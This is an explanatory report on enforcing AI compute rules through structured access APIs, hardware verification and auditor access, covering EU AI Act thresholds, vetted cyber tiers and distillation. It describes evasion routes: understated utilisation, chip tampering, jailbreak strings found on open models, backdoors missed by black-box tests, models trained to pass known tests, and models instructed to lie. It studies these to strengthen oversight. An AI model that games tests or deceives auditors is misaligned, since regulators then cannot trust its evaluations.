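# Structured Access APIs and Hardware Mechanisms for Enforcing AI Compute Rules and Safety Standards

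## What compute rules require and why compliance is hard to check

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") that developers use to build and run it. Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Governments have written rules based on FLOP counts, who may own which chips, and how finished models behave in tests. Most of the people with first-hand knowledge of these facts work for the companies the rules bind.

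Two kinds of technology could give outsiders independent evidence about compliance. Structured access lets people use or study a model through a controlled interface without giving them its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or beside AI chips that help verify or enforce rules.

### Why regulators count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for regulating compute because chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, cannot be copied easily. It calls compute detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because sellers can withhold chips; and quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and inspectors can count them. A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties.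 TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training).

Most product law deals with how people use a product, but regulators have reason to look at AI training too. Frontier training is easier to find than deployment because it happens in fewer places and on more machines. Running one copy of a finished model takes relatively little hardware, copies are easy to move, and thieves can steal weights that a company meant to keep, so a regulator who waits for deployment may never find every place where a dangerous model runs.

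AI hardware is easier to quantify than its use. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that a cluster's capacity follows from the specifications of its chips, whereas measures of the compute that went into a particular model were not yet fully standardised in 2024. An inspector could count 10,000 chips in a data centre without learning what they ran last month.

### The rules now in force

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. The best-known one is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps that number and lets the Commission change it as technology changes.

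The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is less capable than meeting the threshold would suggest. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument, according to its *General FAQ*.

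*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models in this class to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also report serious incidents and secure both the models and the machines they run on. The EU's AI Office can demand their technical documentation, which covers computing resources and energy consumption.

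The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before these powers took effect, the evaluation unit had only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

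US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. It also required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable, but adds that the accuracy of the reports has not been tested with a company that has something to hide.

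Since October 2022, American export controls issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using performance limits to define which chips are covered. They also apply to chipmaking equipment, and a rule of November 2026 extends them to some remote use of chips. The controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. Ansari points out that the controls provide none of these abilities. The Chip Security Act is an attempt to provide part of what is missing, using a chip's location.

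### What a reported figure rests on

Compute thresholds depend on figures that the regulated company supplies. Ansari compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether those figures are accurate or whether a company has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

In the EU the provider even chooses the method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any estimate that is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. They offer two formulas. One starts from the design of the model: for many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The other starts from the machines. In the notation of the European Commission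 (2025),

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U its utilisation, the share of that peak which it achieves on average.

Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second, which is close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and suppose it runs at 40% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip performs

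10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

Ten thousand such chips perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

An outsider might learn the number of chips (N) from purchase records, each chip's peak performance (H) from a data sheet and, roughly, the length of the run (L) from the electricity bill. Utilisation (U) is recorded in the developer's own logs. If the developer of this 29-day run reported 30% utilisation, its total would be 7.5 × 10^24, well under the threshold. An honest developer could also report a total under the threshold, because the 30% margin allows a reported 7.7 × 10^24 when the true total is 10^25.

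Even with a perfect meter on every chip, a verifier would need to know what each block of computation was for, because the rules count only some of it. Providers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they threw away. They may leave out evaluations, exploratory research, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a second model learns from.

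Undeclared machines are also hard to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. The cluster in the example is right at that limit. A thousand of the same chips would need about 289 days for the same job, but could run in a much less conspicuous building. Ownership records are also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A cluster of 10,000 chips, 0.05% of the world total, could be among them.

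### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts twenty proposed hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. Monitoring shows how people use computing resources. The simplest example is a cloud company's billing records, which already list chip types and chip-hours. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, preferably without exposing the trade secrets behind it. The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. Enforcement constrains or penalises a violator. For example, a cloud company can close an account, and some proposals would make a chip slow down once its permission to run expires.

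A mechanism can do one of these jobs and be useless for the others. A power meter may show that a building draws 10 megawatts around the clock, but nobody can tell from that alone whether the building is training AI or running a climate simulation. Export controls enforce rules with rather little monitoring.

The mechanisms for checking compliance also differ in readiness. Ansari rates billing records, power metering, physical inspection and export controls as deployable today. On-chip FLOP meters, cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained and off-switches inside chips still need research, and a treaty between rival states would depend most on these.

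### Who might cheat

How strong a check must be to count as secure depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states.

A company that wants to avoid licence costs or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software and procedure. Existing techniques can in principle address these weaknesses, and high-end chips already include some of them, such as a start-up check that blocks software the manufacturer has not signed. A well-funded group in a permissive country can also attack selected chips physically, using commercially available equipment. Such an attack could expose the keys inside a chip or corrupt any counter that limits its use.

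States have specialised laboratories and can realistically defeat the protections on one chip they possess, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive to be plausible. Ansari therefore worries more about a state corrupting a chip's design or manufacture, because a single hidden flaw would then be in every chip in a production run.

For companies and non-state groups, Ansari asks only that cheating cost more than complying. For states, the aim is tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves detectable traces. Inspectors would look for these traces much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Neither standard requires tamper-proof hardware, which would prevent interference altogether. Tamper evidence is a sensible standard, but it only works if inspectors can examine the chips.

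### Hashes, signatures and challenge-response

Many of the proposed checks rely on a few old tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and with a sound function it is impractical to find two files that share one. A developer can therefore hash its training log in March and hand over only the hash. If an inspector asks for the log in June, the developer has to produce the original, because an edited version would not match. A match shows that the log has not changed since March, but not that it was accurate then. If the file is short or guessable, the developer should add a random string before hashing it; otherwise the inspector could hash every likely candidate to find the match.

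A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret private key. Producing a valid signature requires that key, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that the message has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the message is true. If the private key leaks, a valid signature no longer identifies the signer. Much of chip security consists of keeping a key where the chip's owner cannot read it.

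Old signatures stay valid, so a cheater could record a good answer and send it again. Challenge-response prevents this. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip signs and returns it. A recorded answer fails because nobody could have signed the new number in advance. The chip can also sign the number together with a hash of the software it has loaded, and the verifier can time the reply to get some information about how far away the chip is.

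### How many checks are enough

Re-examining every hour of a training run would cost about as much as the run did. Random sampling is far cheaper. Suppose that a fraction p of the prover's records are false and that the verifier picks records at random. Each pick misses the cheating with probability 1 − p. All of k independent picks miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

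1 − (1 − p)^k.

If cheating affects 1% of records and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of missing it is (0.99)^300, or about 0.05, so the checks catch it about 95% of the time. This holds whether there are ten thousand records or ten million. If the cheating affects only 0.1% of records, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If checks miss false records half the time, 300 checks have only about a 78% chance of catching cheating in 1% of the records. The prover must also be unable to predict the sample or alter the records after learning it. To prevent undetected alterations, the prover gives the verifier hashes of all the records before the sample is drawn, which would reveal any later changes.

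More checks cannot uncover records that are missing from the pool being sampled, such as those of an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity becomes intractable before any other part of policing an agreement does.

### The model and the machines

A verifier could know to within a percent how much compute went into a model and still not know whether it gives dangerous advice or deceives its users. Finding that out requires testing the model, which a controlled interface allows without handing over the weights. But even testers who find alarming behaviour may learn nothing about how many chips the developer owns or which country they are in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models and verification of chips' locations and workloads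 as separate research problems.

Checking compliance with European law requires evidence about the machines, for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and about the model, for the testing duties. A tester who works through an interface has to trust that the model behind it is the one the company serves to its customers. One way to check is to have the chip that runs the model sign a hash of its weights.

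## Keeping a model behind an interface

A developer can publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, or keep them on its own servers and answer requests over the internet. Programs usually send these requests through an application programming interface (API). In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that it is better to keep potentially dangerous models on the developer's servers, because a company that runs every copy can limit and observe what users do and withdraw their access.

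### Shevlane's argument

Earlier debate about responsible release mostly concerned which code and models to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thought that choosing what to publish could never separate good uses from bad ones, because people who know enough to use a model for one purpose generally know enough to use it for others. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users got no text at all unless they found a substitute for the code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Publication is also irreversible, and recipients can pass copies on.

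Shevlane proposed letting people use some of a model's abilities without giving them the model itself. This takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. These controls depend on keeping the weights from users, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

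OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of a model kept behind an interface. The company classed proposed uses as generally safe, forbidden or to be decided case by case, and it could revise these categories at any time.

### The path of one request

A security tester at a bank might ask a model to help find out whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the bank's software. A criminal could send the same request, so the model's developer needs to know something about the sender.

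A provider first checks the user's identity. OpenAI checks a government ID for individuals who want looser cybersecurity restrictions, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It also requires a physical security key, a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy to another machine. Checking identity lets a provider enforce age limits and regional bans, and keep a record linking the account to a person or organisation.

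A permission tier then determines which models the tester can use and how readily those models refuse requests. In OpenAI's system, after approval, the bank's administrator must still enable the tier for a user or project, and it must also be switched on for the request. The provider can therefore record which permission the tester used, and it can also enforce quotas at this point.

Next, automated filters check for forbidden topics. OpenAI's system-level controls can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. The chosen model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. Another filter can screen the answer before the tester sees it and catch dangerous material that wasn't apparent from the question. These steps can enforce bans on particular kinds of help, and the system can record a dated flag for each intervention.

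Logging matters because a single request often looks innocent. A reviewer who can see an account's history may notice that it has spent a week probing a company its owner does not work for. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the cyber safeguards on Claude models for vetted users, requires data retention and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. If reviewers find misuse, the provider can suspend the account, and the logs show what the provider knew and how quickly it acted.

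A regulator could use such records to check whether a company applies its own rules, or to reconstruct a serious incident of the kind that EU law obliges some providers to report. But the company may not have the logs. Anthropic lets exempt organisations use the programme without data retention, and it plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. A regulator might therefore have to ask the customer for the records, or might find that nobody kept them.

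### Admission to the vetted programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both run tiered programmes for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default cap on an organisation's users |
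| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Usually standard safeguards on the newest models |
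| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. Red Team Access takes longer and has stricter requirements. An established testing firm must show one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Applicants also attest that they run background checks on staff and control outgoing network traffic. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks,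 are forbidden in every tier.

OpenAI weighs risk and the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It says buying a contract does not guarantee admission. OpenAI and Anthropic normally limit access to the customer's own security work. Anthropic makes an exception for approved services in which a security firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished, reviewed product.

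These rules are much stricter than an ordinary sign-up form, but they cannot establish what an approved employee will do later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* application form states that the company does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer who never touches the weights can still collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found in Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original provider's filters and logs don't cover the resulting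 "student" model, and the provider can't suspend its users.

In September 2026 the US NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and counted millions of exchanges since late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies allegedly spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and intermediaries. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development.

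Shevlane suggested quotas as a defence, but a quota on each account does little against a buyer with many accounts. A million prompts spread over 10,000 accounts is only 100 per account. Providers also hide most of a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful as training data, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes prompts designed to extract it. The same prompting methods have innocent uses, so misuse is difficult to detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), compared detection to finding needles in an enormous haystack and thought that sharing information between American labs could help.

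The agencies also recommended such sharing and better detection, and advised companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies suggested telling legitimate researchers, but a provider has to recognise them first. An outside tester mistaken for a distiller would get false evidence about the model.

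Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a model a useful start in learning to reason, but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them.

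The technical case for doubt, which Lambert makes in *How distillation is used today*, is that distillation mainly helps with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. Long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores, come afterward and now account for a larger share of final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert thinks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came too late to help train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the agencies list it among the 18 American models that Moonshot distilled for K2 and K3.

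Traffic records can show that a company collected many answers from a model, but not how much those answers improved the company's own model. Lambert's account of training suggests that copying is unlikely to explain everything Chinese labs have achieved. His account is less reassuring for a provider guarding one dangerous skill, because he expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new domain. A rival could defeat that provider's restrictions without reproducing the whole model.

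### Resold access

Someone who only wants to use a restricted model can go to a reseller. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that get around the ban with large networks of fraudulent accounts. The provider's log then records a customer the reseller invented, so the provider doesn't know who is typing the requests. Suspending one account does little if the reseller can send the traffic through another.

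Criminals also use such services. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to easily available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Access to a vetted tier should be harder to resell. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to share or sell it and make them responsible for everything done with their credentials. OpenAI also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, and Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers and disables long-lived login keys there. A customer's dishonest employee could still pass on the model's answers. These measures also do nothing to stop reselling in the ordinary tiers, where a reseller needs only accounts that look like everyone else's.

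### Published weights

An interface restricts access to a capability only while no comparable model is available for download. Once a model's weights are public, users can run it without identity checks or logging, and the developer cannot recall it. The British warning about open models shows that attackers can already do this for some of their work.

Shevlane discusses ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own machine. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or design the model so that small changes to the weights ruin its performance. He considers these methods hard to make work, because users have so much control over their own computers. A developer that wants to publish an unrestricted model also has no reason to apply them.

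Keeping the most capable models behind interfaces for some months has value because vetted defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Distilling these models into an open-weight model may shorten that period.

### Who checks the developer

The company that sells access also writes the rules, judges violations and keeps the logs. It may treat a valuable customer leniently or shut out a critic, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had done either. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic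 acknowledged that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. His main answer is that governments can set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as they do with shops that sell alcohol. He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power, because each user can then use the model as they please but has no say over what others do with it. And some tools, such as workplace surveillance software, mostly help people who already have authority, since employees cannot use them on their bosses.

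The warning against treating open release as democracy is fair, but it does not justify letting a company supervise itself. Shevlane's main answer works only if an outsider has the right to inspect the company's logs and a way to tell whether they are complete. Daily hashes of the logs would let a regulator detect later edits, but not requests the company never logged.

### The cost to research

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later. Researchers who can only use the model through an interface need the developer's permission for all of this, and the developer may change or retire the model halfway through a study. Vetting restricts access further. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and an independent researcher can apply only for the lowest tier of either cybersecurity programme.

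Prices and regional bans also push academics towards the resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market of unofficial services that sell discounted access to leading models without regional limits. Some mislead buyers about which model they supply, so a scientist may publish results about one model after testing another.

Shevlane thinks better interfaces could restore some of the access researchers lose when a developer withholds a model's weights. The developer could approve and carry out a researcher's proposed changes to the model, or run the researcher's analysis software on its own servers and send back the results. Similar arrangements could serve auditors. For laboratories that cannot afford such a system, he suggests a shared hub that hosts models from many developers and has its own experts decide who may use which abilities.

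## How much access auditors need and what they get

An AI auditor is an outsider who tests a model and checks its developer's claims about it. Most auditors work through an interface much like the one customers use, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Whether this access is enough depends on what they are trying to find out.

### What auditors can test at each level

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to ask the model a thousand exam questions about dangerous chemistry and count the correct answers. The count is a better measure of what the model knows if the developer supplies a version without refusal training, because an ordinary model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

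Grey-box access lets auditors see some of a model's internals, most often its token probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts on average. An auditor who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905. If the interface reports the probability of any token the auditor names, the auditor can calculate the reply's probability without sampling, by feeding in the reply and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A reply of four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation covers only one wording, so a reply that the model could phrase in many ways takes more work.

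White-box access adds the weights, the gradients (which show how small changes would affect the model's output) and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user's opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the model's replies to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. An auditor with the activations can train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If no such program can do better than chance, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to the user's politics. One failed attempt would be weaker evidence, because the auditor's program may have been too crude.

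Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, source code, documentation and results of the company's own tests. Even full access to the model's weights doesn't give an auditor any of these.

### Why black-box audits miss things

Auditors can find failures by querying a language model, but they cannot rule out others this way. The model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box testing is unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

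Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If a system refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. An auditor who cannot switch the filter off does not know what an attacker would get by evading it. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their decisions.

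Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on an openly published model. Researchers used the open model's gradients to find strings of text that defeated its safeguards, and the same strings then worked on the closed models. An auditor limited to black-box queries could therefore have weaker tools than an outsider who has downloaded an open model.

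Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models, including human-written prompts, compete well with white-box ones. They also say nobody can yet analyse a large model's internals thoroughly enough to guarantee its behaviour. Their evidence supports giving auditors more tools, but it does not show that full access would make an audit conclusive.

### Research interfaces

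Developers can give auditors more access without handing over a model's weights. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what an interface built for researchers should offer. They reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability (the study of how models work inside) had relied only on a developer's API. Academics said they had dropped whole projects for lack of access. Others had published explanations that later proved wrong. One had attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had not had that training.

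The research API they propose has five features beyond ordinary sampling:

- information about the model, including its size, fine-tuning and training data
- token probabilities and a choice of how the model picks its next token
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning on the researcher's own examples, and more flexible methods for trusted users
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

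Only researchers the company trusts would get the most sensitive features, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide on each project. Bucknall and Trager left out any way to inspect or change activations and weights because they thought this information too sensitive and the methods that use it too immature. They warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the weights.

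Casper and colleagues go further with what they call "de facto white-box" access. As in Shevlane's proposal, the developer's servers run the auditor's analysis program and return only the results. In one version, auditors write and debug their program on a mock model and mock data that they can examine freely, then submit it to run on the real ones.

A structured access API for auditors has to restrict what it returns. A small subset of the weights would reveal little, but the results of certain calculations on weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct much more. Casper and colleagues therefore expect disputes over individual requests and want a procedure for settling them. Cryptographic proofs and isolated areas of a chip might eventually protect both sides, but in 2024 designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface was still an open research problem.

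### Access levels and the European rules

AI providers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code does not specify what is appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to fill this gap, each including everything in the one before.

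| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box queries, versions without refusal training, versions from different points in training, raw reasoning, filters that evaluators can switch off | Token probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, filter responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to filters |
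| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, design and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, tool configurations, settings used in deployment | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Large jump in capability | Step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
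| Matching term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The bottom row is Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, in which best practice means what providers generally accept, the state of the art goes beyond that, and more innovative methods go further still. They treat AL1 as the minimum for signatories, partly by inference. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators the least restricted versions of a model, with its reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should also provide these versions before release, because the risks and costs are similar. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently, and that using best-practice or even state-of-the-art methods may not be enough to comply.

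Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which is below the minimum Charnock and colleagues propose. They think AL2 is clearly feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards, such as non-disclosure agreements and API access, can probably handle the rest. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

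Labels such as "grey-box" can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues also classify some access to activations as grey-box, but their list for AL2 does not include it. A published audit therefore needs to list what the auditors could do, not just name their access level.

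Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office a way to get access to models independently of the Code. The Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission may request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that withholds access risks the same fines as for other violations.

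The article does not name activations or fine-tuning. "Other technical means" could plausibly cover both, but a company might contest that. The Office also needs people who can use what it obtains, and its small evaluation unit will probably rely on the outside experts.

### When queries can replace access

A common assumption in this debate is that deeper access makes audits better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating auditors with different resources. Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes in the information available to it and outputs a verdict. They varied how deep into the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

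| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect a lie | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

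**Fairness.** The classifiers in this task make yes-or-no predictions about people in two groups, and the fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on artificial data and rewarded or penalised the gap to different degrees, to produce both fair and unfair models for the probe. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the three hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

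Deeper access to the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, which any auditor can average. For an auditor who only counts predictions, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most 0.5 with two people from each group and at most 0.1 with fifty.

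In the swapped-answers case, the auditor asks about one person, but the developer secretly runs the model on another and reports that result. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes who resembled the original person but got the opposite prediction, with about the same model confidence. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

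With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer another 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the substituted person that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

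These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with access to every layer would often be wrong under typical settings. Access also mattered less against a developer who cheated carelessly. When Goyal and colleagues stopped matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. A more determined developer could also fabricate the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer, but did not test it.

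The third task was detecting lies by real language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, with sizes in billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer under instructions to deceive counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. The probe received the question and reply but not the hidden instructions. Higher access levels added a summary of the token probabilities and then activations from six depths of the model.

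Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Raising the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. The score from 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one. Using 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer together gave 0.98. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with all 3,000 transcripts.

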